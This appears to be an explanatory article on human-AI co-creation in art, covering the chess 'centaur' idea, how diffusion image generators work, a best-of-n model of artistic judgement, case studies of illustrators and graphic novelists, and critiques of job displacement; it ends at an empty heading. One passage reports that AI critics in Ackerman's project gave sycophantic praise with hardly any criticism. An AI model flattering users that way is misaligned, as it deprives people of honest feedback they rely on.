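# Human-AI co-creation in art: the centaur approach, feedback loops and the displacement of creative work

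## What a centaur is and how artists use generative tools

In human-AI co-creation, a person and an AI system both contribute to a piece of art over several exchanges. The AI system is a generative tool, meaning software that has learned patterns from many existing works and produces new images, text or sound in response to a prompt, which may consist of words or images. Supporters of this way of working often call the person and the software together a centaur, a term from chess for a person who works with a machine and directs it, each doing what it does better. Artists, publishers and researchers disagree about how well the term fits what happens in studios, and about how much paid work the tools take away.

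One example is an illustration that The New Yorker commissioned in 2026 for a profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The magazine hired David Szauder, a mixed-media artist who had worked with collage and generative art for over a decade. *Your article about AI doesn't need AI art* (2026), by Cath Virginia, an art director at the news site The Verge, describes his process. Szauder sent the magazine about 15 sketches, and one of them led to the final picture, in which a cluster of alternative Altman faces hovers around the real one. After deciding how to place the figure and its heads, he worked on the faces with Photoshop and AI editing, corrected the flawed results by hand, tried several versions of the clothing and kept adjusting the light. Virginia thought the picture conveyed the story, but she criticized the uneven likeness of the faces, which a portrait illustrator could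 have controlled.

Szauder was working in a feedback loop, in which the artist repeatedly tries something, gets a quick response, judges it and revises. Such loops are much older than AI. *reComposer* (2026), a paper on planning tools for image generation, draws on earlier research to describe creative work as iterative and nonlinear, with painters thinking about composition, light and dark, and colour separately. Generative tools shorten the wait for a response and take over some of the making between judgements.

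In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) reports the hours he spent on a picture book of 15 illustrations. He built software that turned the themes, colours and style of about 200 of his earlier works into settings he could select. It queued many variants of each prompt and sent them to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, while he did other things. He then chose which images to use and retouched them by hand. The main drawing stage took 1.2 hours, compared with 1,203.6 hours for a book he drew by hand in 2020. Retouching took 235.3 hours out of a total of 320.4. He spent 72 of those hours making the style agree from page to page, 61 on continuity between scenes and 44 on faces and expressions. Removing small generated errors and evening out textures took only 12.

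These figures come from one illustrator, who studied his own work on two different books. They leave out the time he spent building the software. The method also relied on a body of work that had taken him years to make, as he acknowledges, so a beginner could not expect the same saving.

### How an image generator works

Most current image generators are diffusion models, according to *Premier* (2026), a paper on fitting such generators to individual tastes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, meaning random static like that on an untuned television, from pictures. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual modern recipe. The developer takes a real picture, x₀, and some static, ε, and blends them:

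xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

When t is 0 the blend is the clean picture, and when t is 1 it is pure static. The developer feeds the blend, the value of t and a description of the picture into a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The network predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the static. Training repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the squared error of that prediction across a huge collection of pictures and all levels of noise.

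If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and a static value of −0.4, the blend at t = 0.5 is 0.2, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. To undo the noise, the program subtracts half the prediction from the blend, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original brightness.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to predict a direction, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. One large step would produce a blur, because many different pictures could lie behind the same static and the first prediction is roughly an average of them all. Each step narrows the possibilities, so the next prediction is sharper. An art director writing in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 compared watching this happen in Midjourney to watching a Polaroid develop. Different starting static leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield a batch of variants.

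The prompt acts at every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the program converts the text into numbers, and that certain layers of the network, the cross-attention layers, combine those numbers with the emerging image. Many generators then strengthen the effect by a method known as classifier-free guidance, which *Taming Text-to-Sounding Video Generation via Advanced Modality Condition and Interaction* (2025) also describes for video. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The program starts from the prediction without the prompt and moves towards the other, usually past it:

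guided prediction = without + w × (with − without)

At w = 1 the program uses the prediction made with the prompt. Higher values push the picture closer to the prompt, but often make the results less varied. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, runs the whole procedure on a compressed version of the image, which saves much computation.

### What an artist can steer

Text prompts are the most common way to control generative tools, but they are fairly imprecise. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), which is based on interviews and prototyping with artists, reports that artists often find text insufficient for precise edits. A prompt such as "a tired woman at a window, evening light" doesn't specify the angle of her head.

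Images give the program more information than text prompts do. In one of the prototypes, the artist supplies a structure image, which sets the composition, and a reference image, whose style the program applies to that composition. Kawa does something similar professionally when he uses his own earlier work as a reference to keep a style consistent.

An artist can also start from a rough sketch and set how far the result may depart from it, usually with a slider. The program treats the sketch as x₀ in the blending formula and begins partway through the process instead of at pure static. If it begins at t = 0.3, the sketch has a weight of 0.7 in the starting blend, and the finished picture will largely keep its layout. If it begins at t = 0.8, the sketch has a weight of only 0.2, and the result can differ greatly from it.

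Finally, the artist can mark one region, such as a hand or a patch of sky, and have the program regenerate only that region. The 2025 study's prototype for this let people sketch directly onto an existing image, so they did not have to describe the change in words.

### Where the centaur comes from

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each player used a PC running chess software of his choice. Kasparov named the format "Advanced Chess", and others came to call the human-computer pair a centaur.

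In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that the computers prevented tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. They also removed one of his advantages. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but their match with computers ended 3–3. The Independent's chess columnist wrote that the only decent chess came in a five-minute playoff, when neither man had time to use his laptop.

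The better-known event took place in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of players and computers. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* records that about 50 teams from twenty countries played in the qualifier, and that the grandmasters and leading computer teams joined after that. Two entries running on Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. In the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

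Cramton and Stephen, who used three ordinary PCs, explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or the programs' suggestions, and each explored some of the resulting lines. When one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared different programs' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each program evaluated certain kinds of position, and sometimes overruled the machines. At move 23 of a decisive game against Dobrov, almost every program rated a pawn move best, but they moved the queen because they thought this would obstruct the only plan that made sense for him.

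Kasparov concluded from the result that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The formula rests heavily on one tournament, and the human advantage did not last, since a team driven by Hydra won the next event in April 2006. The two men were weak tournament players, but they had prepared their openings thoroughly and knew their software very well, and the format rewarded those skills.

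The idea spread well beyond chess. In a blog post, Boucher quotes the writer Nicky Case, who concluded from the 2005 result that AI is best at choosing answers and humans at choosing questions. Some writers use "centaur" only for a clean division of labour and "cyborg" where human and machine tasks intertwine. Boucher doubts that the distinction holds for generative tools, and says he has never found a pure centaur use of them. One writer he cites went back and forth with the software 118 times trying to get a picture of a centaur with a robotic upper half. The broader sense of "centaur", a person who directs a machine, covers both ways of working.

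The rules of chess determine who wins, so a player can find out whether overruling the computer was a good idea. Art has no such rule to show whether an illustrator's ninth variant is better than the fourth, so the artist or client has to decide what counts as better as well as which variant to choose.

### Four ways of using the tools

Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026), in *Artly*, sort creative uses of generative AI into one-shot generation, co-creation, ideation and feedback on the artist's own work. These uses differ mainly in how much of the making the artist does.

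In one-shot generation, a person asks for a finished piece in a single request. Popular tools such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly centre on this, and Rajabli and colleagues note that the controls added to these products mostly serve to edit or repeat an existing output. Earlier research that they review associates one-shot generation with fixation, which means getting stuck on one idea or way of working, and with homogenisation, in which different people's work becomes more alike.

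In co-creation, the person contributes throughout the process. *PaintCopilot* (2026) presents software that adds brushstrokes to a painting in progress and lets the user adjust how much it intervenes. One tester said that they had to wait for each result with Stable Diffusion, while using this software felt more like changing the painting in real time. Another liked the brushstrokes but found the software's tool for filling in a region less effective than ordinary image generators.

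Artists can also use AI only to find ideas (ideation) and not to carry them out (implementation). The art director at the Columbia Journalism Review made dozens of Midjourney images for each article in one issue, went through them with an editor to see what worked, and only then briefed professional illustrators. In 2023, the art director judged the generators unable to produce final art, but the tools have improved greatly since.

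Critique leaves both the idea and the execution to the artist. In Artly, a program by Rajabli and colleagues, the artist uploads an unfinished illustration and collects reference images. The program extracts style tags from the references, such as "warm tones", which the artist can edit. It then comments on anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colour with that style in mind, and can give step-by-step instructions for fixing a problem. Researchers have studied this use much less than the other three. It can also overlap with them. *SakugaFlow* (Kawamura and Rekimoto, 2025) describes a drawing program for beginners in which an AI tutor gives advice on the drawing, while an image generator helps to produce each stage from rough sketch to final finish.

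### The terms of the dispute

Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it, while synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. If judges give an illustrator's work 5 out of 10, the software's work 7, and their joint work 6, there is augmentation but no synergy, and a client who cares only about the score would do better to use the software alone. The 2005 freestyle chess result impressed people because it looked like synergy.

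Displacement is the loss of paid work because clients or employers use AI instead of people, or need fewer people. It can happen even when AI does augment artists' work. Kawa's hours per book fell by 85%, so publishers would have to commission nearly seven times as many books to give illustrators the same hours of work. Whether buyers would want anywhere near that many depends on demand elasticity, which is how strongly the amount bought responds to a change in price.

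Researchers use effect sizes to compare results from studies with different scoring scales. An effect size is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely individual results spread. If artists who use AI score 6.5 on average, artists who don't score 6, and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If illustration jobs on a freelance website fall by 20% after an image generator appears, while jobs in a trade unaffected by AI fall by 5%, the estimated effect of the generator is a drop of 15 percentage points. This assumes that jobs in both trades would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

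Supporters of human-AI collaboration say artists do best when they propose ideas, let the tool respond in seconds, and do the judging and revising themselves. Critics say this understates how much paid work is disappearing, and that some artists who keep their jobs become what the writer Cory Doctorow calls reverse centaurs, workers who serve a machine and take the blame for its errors. Others refuse to use the tools because developers trained them on artists' work without permission or because the results are not good enough. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) found that 85% of the 378 professionals surveyed never use generative AI in their work, though the way they were recruited may have drawn in more people with strong objections.

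## The case for AI as a collaborator that gives fast feedback

Remo Pareschi, a computer scientist at the University of Molise in Italy, built a theory of art around the centaur in his book *Centaur Art* (2024). He uses the term "centauric intelligence" for the integration of human and artificial intelligence. *It might pave the way for novel forms of artistic expression*, a Live Science article that reprints part of the book, gives the core of his argument. Pareschi thinks people who ask whether AI will surpass human artists, as it surpassed chess players, are asking the wrong question, because art has no winner.

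He sees AI as helping artists carry out powerful work of their own where inspiration, conception and originality matter most. He expects it to automate routine work, such as brochures, some commercial illustration and video game characters, and he accepts that people who live on such work have reason to worry. He takes reassurance from the history of photography, which some nineteenth-century critics dismissed as mechanical and uncreative, and of film, where others later opposed sound and colour. He also draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that technology causes unemployment only as a "temporary phase of maladjustment", after which new kinds of work appear. That may be true of an economy over decades but offer little help to an illustrator whose commissions stop this year.

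Pareschi's *Beyond Human and Machine* (2024) traces the idea to the computing pioneers J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Licklider wrote in 1960 of a symbiosis in which people and computers would make up for each other's weaknesses. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could amplify a person's ability to solve complex problems, partly by giving interactive feedback. Pareschi asks when a designer should hand part of a person's job to a machine. He calls a centaur system monotonic if the machine does at least what the person did before and fits the rest of the process, and non-monotonic if the change may break something that used to work. An image generator that alters a character's face from page to page would be non-monotonic, though it might suggest a picture the artist would never have drawn. Pareschi thinks non-monotonic systems carry more risk and more potential for innovation.

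His definition of a centaur is broad enough to include a call centre where software answers the simple calls and people take the difficult ones, an arrangement that needs fewer people. He also grants that in chess the best choice may be to replace the human altogether. Calling a partnership a centaur therefore doesn't guarantee the artist a place in it, unless the artist's judgement contributes something the software lacks. The best-known account of what that judgement contributes is much older than image generators.

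### A conversation with the materials

Donald Schön, who spent years watching professionals at work, described designing as a conversation with the materials of a situation in "Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation", a chapter of his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation* (1992) gives the example of an architecture student, whom he calls Petra, who had drawn six small classroom units for a school. She found them too small in scale to do much with, so she redrew them as three L shapes. When she looked again, she liked the scale better and noticed effects she had not been aiming for. Each L placed two neighbouring grades together, which suited her ideas about teaching, and the new layout created a space that felt like a home base.

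Schön called this cycle seeing, moving and seeing again. He wrote that a move succeeds when "You get what you intend, and you like what you get". Designers need the second look because they can't foresee all the consequences of a move. A school, for example, has to work as a composition, as a place for children and as a way of organising teaching. Petra at first worked only on scale, then took up the other concerns as she noticed them, and her intentions changed along the way. She could not have written a full specification at the start, which is the main reason to doubt that one request for a finished piece can replace the process.

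Schön also held that design knowledge is mostly tacit, so people can use it without being able to state it. Petra could see that a layout was wrong without listing the rules for a good one. This gives supporters of generative tools one of their better arguments, that an artist who cannot describe the light she wants may recognise it at once among a dozen pictures. Tacit knowledge also explains why people get frustrated when they have only a text prompt to work with, since they have to describe something they know only by sight.

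Schön used the word "backtalk" for results that surprise the designer. In an interview with John Bennett (Bennett (1996), *Reflective Conversation with Materials*), he compared two programs that engineering students used at MIT. One was a tutor that diagnosed each student's weaknesses and corrected errors. It bored the students, who found ways to make it give them the answers to their homework. The other, Growltiger, was a design tool with no teaching purpose. Students drew a bridge, put a load on it and watched it bend. Sometimes a structure grew stiffer when they took material away, and they went back to their equations to find out why. They could try many designs quickly, and the students described the program as conversational.

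Schön doubted that a program could reproduce everything a designer does, unless it worked within a single fixed way of seeing the problem. He thought the most promising use of AI in design, by far, was as an assistant. An assistant could improve the cycle of seeing and drawing and give designers a larger stock of earlier examples to try out on their current problem, and image generators come close to doing both.

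Unlike an image generator, though, Growltiger calculated how forces act on a structure, so a student who worked out the cause of a surprise had learned something about bridges. An image generator's surprises come from random noise and from patterns in other people's pictures, so an unexpected shadow may look wonderful and still be impossible in the scene. This is a problem for someone who needs correct anatomy or perspective, but not for someone looking for ideas, which only have to be useful.

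### Why speed matters

The time between a move and the second look limits how often an artist can repeat Schön's cycle. Suppose an illustrator has an eight-hour day to find a direction for a book cover. If each colour sketch takes two hours, she sees four. If a generator returns each picture in seconds and she takes seven and a half minutes to write the prompt, look and decide, she sees 64 and spends almost all of her day on judgement.

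An artist is more willing to try risky ideas when each attempt takes little effort. If she can make only four sketches, she will probably choose four safe ideas, but with 64 she can include a few that are likely to fail.

An artist who gets fast feedback can also drop bad directions sooner. If one direction in four works, and she has to develop each one far enough to see its flaws, she will go through three failures on average before a success. Those failures take six days at two days each, but only an hour at twenty minutes each. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, one novice described this kind of waste, having coloured and shaded a figure before noticing that the perspective of one arm was off.

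Fast feedback matters most when an artist is choosing a combination of elements. The artist can't pick the best palette and the best lighting separately, because a palette that works in morning light may look muddy at dusk. Five compositions, four palettes and three kinds of lighting make 60 possible pictures. Sketching them all at two hours each would take 120 hours, while looking at generated versions would take seven and a half hours.

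*The Centaur and the Minotaur* (Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, 2026), a discussion paper for Britain's Design Council, describes this approach at Zaha Hadid Architects in London. The firm's architects define the brief, set the constraints and generate concept images with Midjourney and similar tools, then take only about 10 to 15 per cent of the images forward to 3D modelling. The firm has reported productivity gains of up to 50 per cent in mid-stage design, and two or three times as many high-quality proposals in competitive bidding. These self-reported figures measure output and don't show whether the firm wins more bids or designs better buildings.

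### Why taste matters more when variants are cheap

A simple model can roughly estimate how much the extra attempts help. If the quality of each variant is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), each quadrupling of the number of variants improves the best one by less than the quadrupling before. On average, a single variant will be at the mean, the best of 4 will be 1.03 standard deviations above it, the best of 16 will be 1.77 above and the best of 64 will be 2.34 above.

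Those figures apply to an artist who always picks the best variant, and real artists make mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the artist's judgement and true quality, so that r = 1 means a perfect eye and r = 0 means guessing. When an artist scores a variant highly, part of the high score reflects real quality and part is error. On average, a variant that she places s standard deviations above the mean is really only r × s above it. For the variant she likes best out of n, this gives:

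expected gain = r × (average best of n)

| Artist's judgement | 1 variant | 4 variants | 16 variants | 64 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| r = 0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| r = 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

An artist with better judgement (r = 0.8) gains 1.41 from looking at 16 variants, while one with weaker judgement (r = 0.4) gains only 0.94 from looking at 64. Going from 4 variants to 64 adds 1.05 for the first artist and 0.52 for the second, so the extra variants are worth twice as much to the artist with twice the judgement. In economic terms, judgement and generation are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other.

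This fits what Schön told Bennett about teaching. He looked for a "gyroscope" in his students, an ability to tell when their own work was good. Students who had it could see a week later that a piece was terrible, while the others were mystified by criticism because the work looked fine to them. He thought people could acquire a gyroscope, but that it took years. If he was right, a faster generator immediately increases the number of variants but hardly improves r.

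The model overstates the tools' benefit in several ways. Variants from one prompt and one generator resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. If the batch shares three quarters of the variation in quality, the best of 16 is only 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, and an artist would do better with four independent sketches of the same average quality. People also tire as they look through more pictures. If r falls from 0.8 with 16 pictures to 0.6 with 64, the gain is 1.40 standard deviations and the extra 48 pictures add nothing.

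A harder problem is that art has no agreed measure of "true quality". A client's rating or the artist's opinion a month later could stand in for it, but these may favour different pictures. An artist who wants to make something that clients don't yet like has no use for feedback that correlates highly with those clients' taste.

The model also covers only one choice from one batch, with no back-and-forth. Suppose an artist who can always identify the best picture generates four variants, picks the best and asks for four variations on it. If these vary around the chosen picture as widely as the first four varied around the average, her final pick after eight pictures will on average be 2.06 standard deviations above the starting mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight from one batch. The assumption is generous, since a good picture is harder to improve than a poor one, but the example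 shows why advocates care more about the loop than about the number of images. Later experiments test how far this holds for real artists.

An artist who repeatedly chooses among AI outputs is not necessarily in charge. Ramalingam and colleagues contrast the centaur with the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. In the minotaur arrangement, the machine frames the problem and generates the options, and people choose among them. An illustrator who types a vague prompt and picks the best of 64 results is close to this, even if she has a good eye. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore recommend that people form their own judgement before they see any AI output. They describe a design research team whose project sponsors received an AI summary of user interviews separately from the researchers' own analysis. The researchers found that questioning the fluent summary took more effort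 than accepting it, and that they sounded defensive when they tried. The team then began doing the human analysis first.

### What novices stand to gain

Advocates also claim that generative tools let more people make art. Pareschi draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who feared that mechanical reproduction would make artworks lose their aura but saw that it could also open art to a wider public. In Pareschi's view, image generators go further because they let more of the public make art as well.

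The best-of-n model gives this claim some support. If a beginner's own drawings average two standard deviations below the generator's pictures, she gains two standard deviations even by picking at random, though the gain is in the picture and not in her ability to draw. A professional whose drawings average one standard deviation above the generator's needs both good taste and many variants to gain anything. With r = 0.8, choosing from four variants leaves her slightly worse off than drawing the picture herself, and choosing from 16 leaves her 0.41 standard deviations better off. With r = 0.4, even 64 variants are not enough for a gain.

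Novices want help with more than the finished picture. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* reports interviews with 13 novice artists in the United States about the early stages of their work. Only three listed using any AI tools. The participants mostly made art for enjoyment, for their journals or to calm down, and their needs fell into four groups.

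The artists wanted to find reference images faster. One gave up on painting certain scenes because they looked too busy, and had written an app to blur the details in photographs. They wanted to see how several references would look together without spending hours in Photoshop. They also wanted feedback from another artist. One regularly asked friends what was wrong with a picture, because he or she could not see that an eye was out of place. Finally, they wanted to learn techniques from guidance suited to their level and materials. Of these needs, only seeing references together mainly calls for new images, while the others concern searching, criticism and teaching.

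The team then built six prototypes from existing AI models and discussed them with 13 novices in four workshops. Participants liked the speed and surprise. One accidentally put the inputs to a style-mixing tool in the wrong order and liked the resulting hard shadows. Another found that failed results could be more useful than successful ones because they were stranger. The 3D tool appealed to people who needed a figure or a city background from a particular angle, though one worried that wrong anatomy would damage their knowledge of real bodies. A tool that made step-by-step tutorials from finished pictures disappointed several people because it seemed to uncover the picture bit by bit. They wanted to see a person start with the gesture and build up form and shading.

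Some participants described drawbacks that the best-of-n model cannot represent. One had imagined a character with a much rounder face than the generator gave her, and regretted seeing the generated version before putting the original idea into words. Another suggested that AI should comment on subjects such as anatomy, where experts agree on what is correct, and leave style and colour to the artist. The same person still preferred a human critic when one was available. Others said they would trust the tools only if developers got artists' permission and paid them for training data.

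The groups were small, and the researchers recruited them largely through universities, social media and personal referrals. The study shows what some novices hoped for and disliked. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's drawing improved, so it remains unclear whether generative tools help beginners become artists.

### Two graphic novellas

A graphic novel, like Kawa's picture book, needs consistent characters and style across many pages. Pareschi recounts that comics creators attacked Sunyata, an Italian graphic novel that the philosopher Francesco D'Isla made with AI-generated images, saying it harmed artistic integrity and fair pay. D'Isla and his publisher replied that the book was a legitimate work and that he had used prompts carefully.

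Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, describes making two such books. *Fork the Vote* is about AI agents that manipulate voters, and *The Steward* is about a city ruled by a benevolent AI. Each is more than 30 pages long and has two alternative endings. Ackerman worked on them between June and September 2025 and wrote a journal entry after each session. Ackerman began by developing about 50 story ideas with Google's Gemini, then used separate AI assistants for particular roles, such as story adviser and layout tutor.

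The feedback came quickly, but at first it wasn't very useful. It was praise for the ideas with hardly any criticism, a common fault of chatbots known as sycophancy. In the best-of-n model, a critic who likes everything doesn't help with choosing. Ackerman responded by creating a "Red Team" of AI critics instructed to disagree. Some AI criticism did change the books. After feedback from one assistant that the script of Fork the Vote told readers things without showing them, Ackerman turned the script's abstract software agents into characters.

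Keeping a consistent style was also difficult. Ackerman planned a textured "indie" look for one book and the clean outlines of Franco-Belgian comics for the other. Four image generators could produce either style in a single picture, but when a character took a new pose the style often drifted, usually towards what Ackerman calls "Cinematic American Realism". Careful prompts did not fix this, so Ackerman adopted the style that the tools could maintain. *The Workflow as Medium* presents the decision as a productive constraint, but it also meant giving up the planned styles because of the software's limits, which an illustrator able to draw them by hand would not have needed to do.

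Fork the Vote took about 18 days to produce, and The Steward took about four. Ackerman credits the learning built into the process, including learning the layout program InDesign from an AI tutor. These figures are calendar days from a journal, not hours of work, and Ackerman had begun The Steward earlier and could reuse the first book's page template. A second book also usually goes faster than the first, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of practice. AI added work too. An assistant that kept the project's notes began to recycle its own earlier text, and Ackerman had to check old chats by hand after finding that one method of keeping the journal favoured recent events.

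In *Assistance, Not Usurpation* (2026), Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis propose a division of labour that would avoid some of these problems. Language models would mainly refine ideas by turning criticism into specific revisions, and the person would make the final decision. They also want the software to ask questions when a request is vague, instead of guessing. Their proposal covers only text models, and they base it partly on the view that such models favour common patterns and tend to produce conventional work, a weakness that resembles Ackerman's trouble with style.

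Human feedback was the scarcest thing in Ackerman's project. AI critics were available at any hour, but human reviewers had little time and responded poorly to written plans, so Ackerman began showing them draft pages. One reader of The Steward pointed out that the book never explained why a population would accept such an overbearing AI, and Ackerman added scenes of the crisis that had brought it to power in response. For Fork the Vote, an AI critic objected that a line of dialogue did not fit the heroine's character profile, but Ackerman kept the line.

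## The objection that talk of collaboration understates lost work

Ackerman could overrule an AI critic because the books were personal projects, with no employer setting the deadline. Most artists who live on their work have a client or employer who decides what to pay for, how soon it must arrive and whether to hire an artist at all. Critics of the centaur idea argue that its supporters generalise from artists in Ackerman's position to those with far less control over how they work.

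### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, set out the best-known version of this argument in "Reverse Centaurs", a September 2025 column for the magazine Locus, and developed it in a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. He wanted to explain why some people say AI has made their work much better while others say it has made their work miserable. Doctorow believes both groups. He calls the first centaurs, because they direct the machine, and the second reverse centaurs, because they serve it. The two groups may use the same software. He wrote in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026) that the most important fact about a technology is "who it does it for and who it does it to".

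Doctorow's example of a centaur in art comes from *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* (2024). A graphic novelist builds a room in The Sims, a computer game in which players design houses, and moves the game's camera around to find views to trace. The game keeps the perspective correct from every angle, which is tedious to do by hand, and she decides what happens in the room and draws it. He also approves of a film editor who uses deepfake software to change where extras in a crowd are looking.

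His example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer. In 2025 the media company Hearst published a summer supplement with a reading list full of books that a chatbot had invented. The writer whose name was on the list was embarrassed and apologised. Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, then noticed that the same man had written nearly all of the 64-page insert. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three, with an experienced journalist overseeing them and a fact-checking department to support them.

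In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow concludes that nobody could have filled the supplement alone without AI, and that the schedule left no time to check what the AI wrote. He calls the freelancer an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's phrase, because Hearst was in effect paying him to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. Doctorow admits that nobody knows whether a boss told the freelancer to use AI. This matters for the argument because a freelancer who uses a chatbot to survive an impossible workload has made a choice of a sort.

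Doctorow, also a freelance writer, compares the man's situation with his own. He once wanted to quote something from a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran about 30 hours of audio through Whisper, a free transcription program, searched the transcripts and listened to the passage to check the wording. He chose when to use the software and had time to check its output.

Kawa's picture book shows that the distinction between a centaur and a reverse centaur depends on control, not on the kind of task. He spent nearly three quarters of his hours retouching generated images, but he had chosen the method, built the software from his own drawings and decided when a page was finished. If a publisher had given him the same images and a week to clean them up, he would have been a reverse centaur doing much the same work.

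### Why the checker's job is hard

People who check a machine's output tend to miss rare errors, a weakness that Doctorow calls "automation blindness". Airport screeners easily spot water bottles, which they see all day, but they often miss the guns and bombs that government testers try to smuggle past them, because they almost never see real ones. Doctorow adds that reviewing someone else's work is harder to do well than doing the work, because it engages the mind less.

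The analogy fits some illustration errors better than others. A hand with six fingers is easy to see, but a coat whose buttons change between pages 4 and 11 is harder to notice, and an illustrator who drew the coat herself would be more likely to remember the buttons. Kawa needed 61 hours to fix continuity in 15 pictures, even though he had designed the characters.

Doctorow thinks companies will mostly choose to create reverse centaurs, for financial reasons. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a December 2025 lecture, he describes two ways a hospital could use software that looks for tumours in X-rays. It could keep its radiologists and have them re-examine any image on which the software disagrees with them. They might then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, and the hospital would find more tumours at a higher cost. Or the hospital could fire nine tenths of its radiologists,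 save $20 million a year, pay the software company $10 million and have the remaining staff approve the machine's diagnoses at high speed. He argues that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI because they expect the second kind of sale.

Publishers face a similar choice. If a publisher buys an image generator and lets its illustrators use the saved time to make better pictures, its costs rise by the price of the software. It saves money if it instead gives one illustrator the work of five. Doctorow's argument about incentives predicts what many employers will want to do, but it isn't evidence of how many have done it. It also applies less to self-employed artists who sell finished pieces to the public.

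### Why "good enough" lowers pay

Doctorow doubts that AI can do an illustrator's job well. He sees art as the transfer of a complex feeling from the artist's mind to the audience's, and he argues that a prompt of a few sentences carries very little of that feeling. The program spreads that little across a million pixels, so the picture seems intentional but communicates almost nothing. He allows that an artist can add more intention by writing detailed prompts, choosing among many variants or retouching the result by hand. These methods are most of what supporters of the feedback loop recommend, so he is closer to them on how art is made than his tone suggests.

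He disagrees with them about what clients will do. He often says that you can lose your job to software that can't do it, because the seller only has to persuade your boss. *AI "Art" and Uncanniness* (2024) argues that entertainment companies have enough market power to sell poor work, so AI is profitable for them as long as they save more on artists than they spend on it.

Molly Crabapple, an American artist and writer, had made a harsher version of the argument two years earlier in a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It's starting now* (2022). She conceded that generated images had faults, including "an excess of fingers", but thought them already good enough for book covers and editorial illustrations, the jobs that pay many illustrators' bills. She rejected the claim that the tools exist to help artists, and compared them to the self-acting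 spinning mule, which British factory owners commissioned in 1825 to break the power of striking textile workers. She predicted that a tiny elite of illustrators would keep working, as a status symbol for their buyers, while the rest would find only dull, badly paid work correcting details such as noses in generated images.

Crabapple also attacked the centaur idea's assumption that artists want to hand over part of their work. "Art is not scrubbing toilets", she wrote, and people become illustrators because they want to draw. Doctorow's graphic novelist is happy to hand over perspective, but another artist might enjoy drawing rooms in perspective. In *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing*, an open letter with the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting, Crabapple made her economic argument more explicit, describing Silicon Valley's investment in AI as a bet against the wages of living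 artists.

The journalist Brian Merchant likewise argues that a machine can push down pay without matching a skilled worker. He wrote a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and his series "AI Killed My Job" collects accounts from artists, translators, technology workers and others. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) describes an instalment with stories from 12 professional copywriters, one of whom had a job with good prospects and became "someone who edits AI". These people came forward because they had lost work, so their accounts describe what the loss is like but don't measure how common it is.

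Image generators can lower the price of an illustrator's work even when their pictures are worse. Suppose a cover by a professional illustrator is worth $800 to a publisher. Before generators, she could charge up to $800. Now the publisher can spend $20 to generate a cover worth $500 to it, a gain of $480. It will hire the illustrator only if it gains at least as much, so it will pay her at most $320. If the generator improves until its cover is worth $700, the most the publisher will pay her falls to $120. Once that no longer covers her time, she loses the job.

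Illustrators are less likely to lose work to AI when their clients see a large difference between their work and a generated picture. The magazine that hired Szauder to portray Sam Altman wanted a particular artist's picture, so a generic one would have been of little use to it. This protection may weaken even without better AI if people stop caring about the difference. Uncanny Magazine's *Something in the Way* warns that audiences will settle for the convenience of "good enough" even where AI does not do better work than artists.

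### Where artists learn

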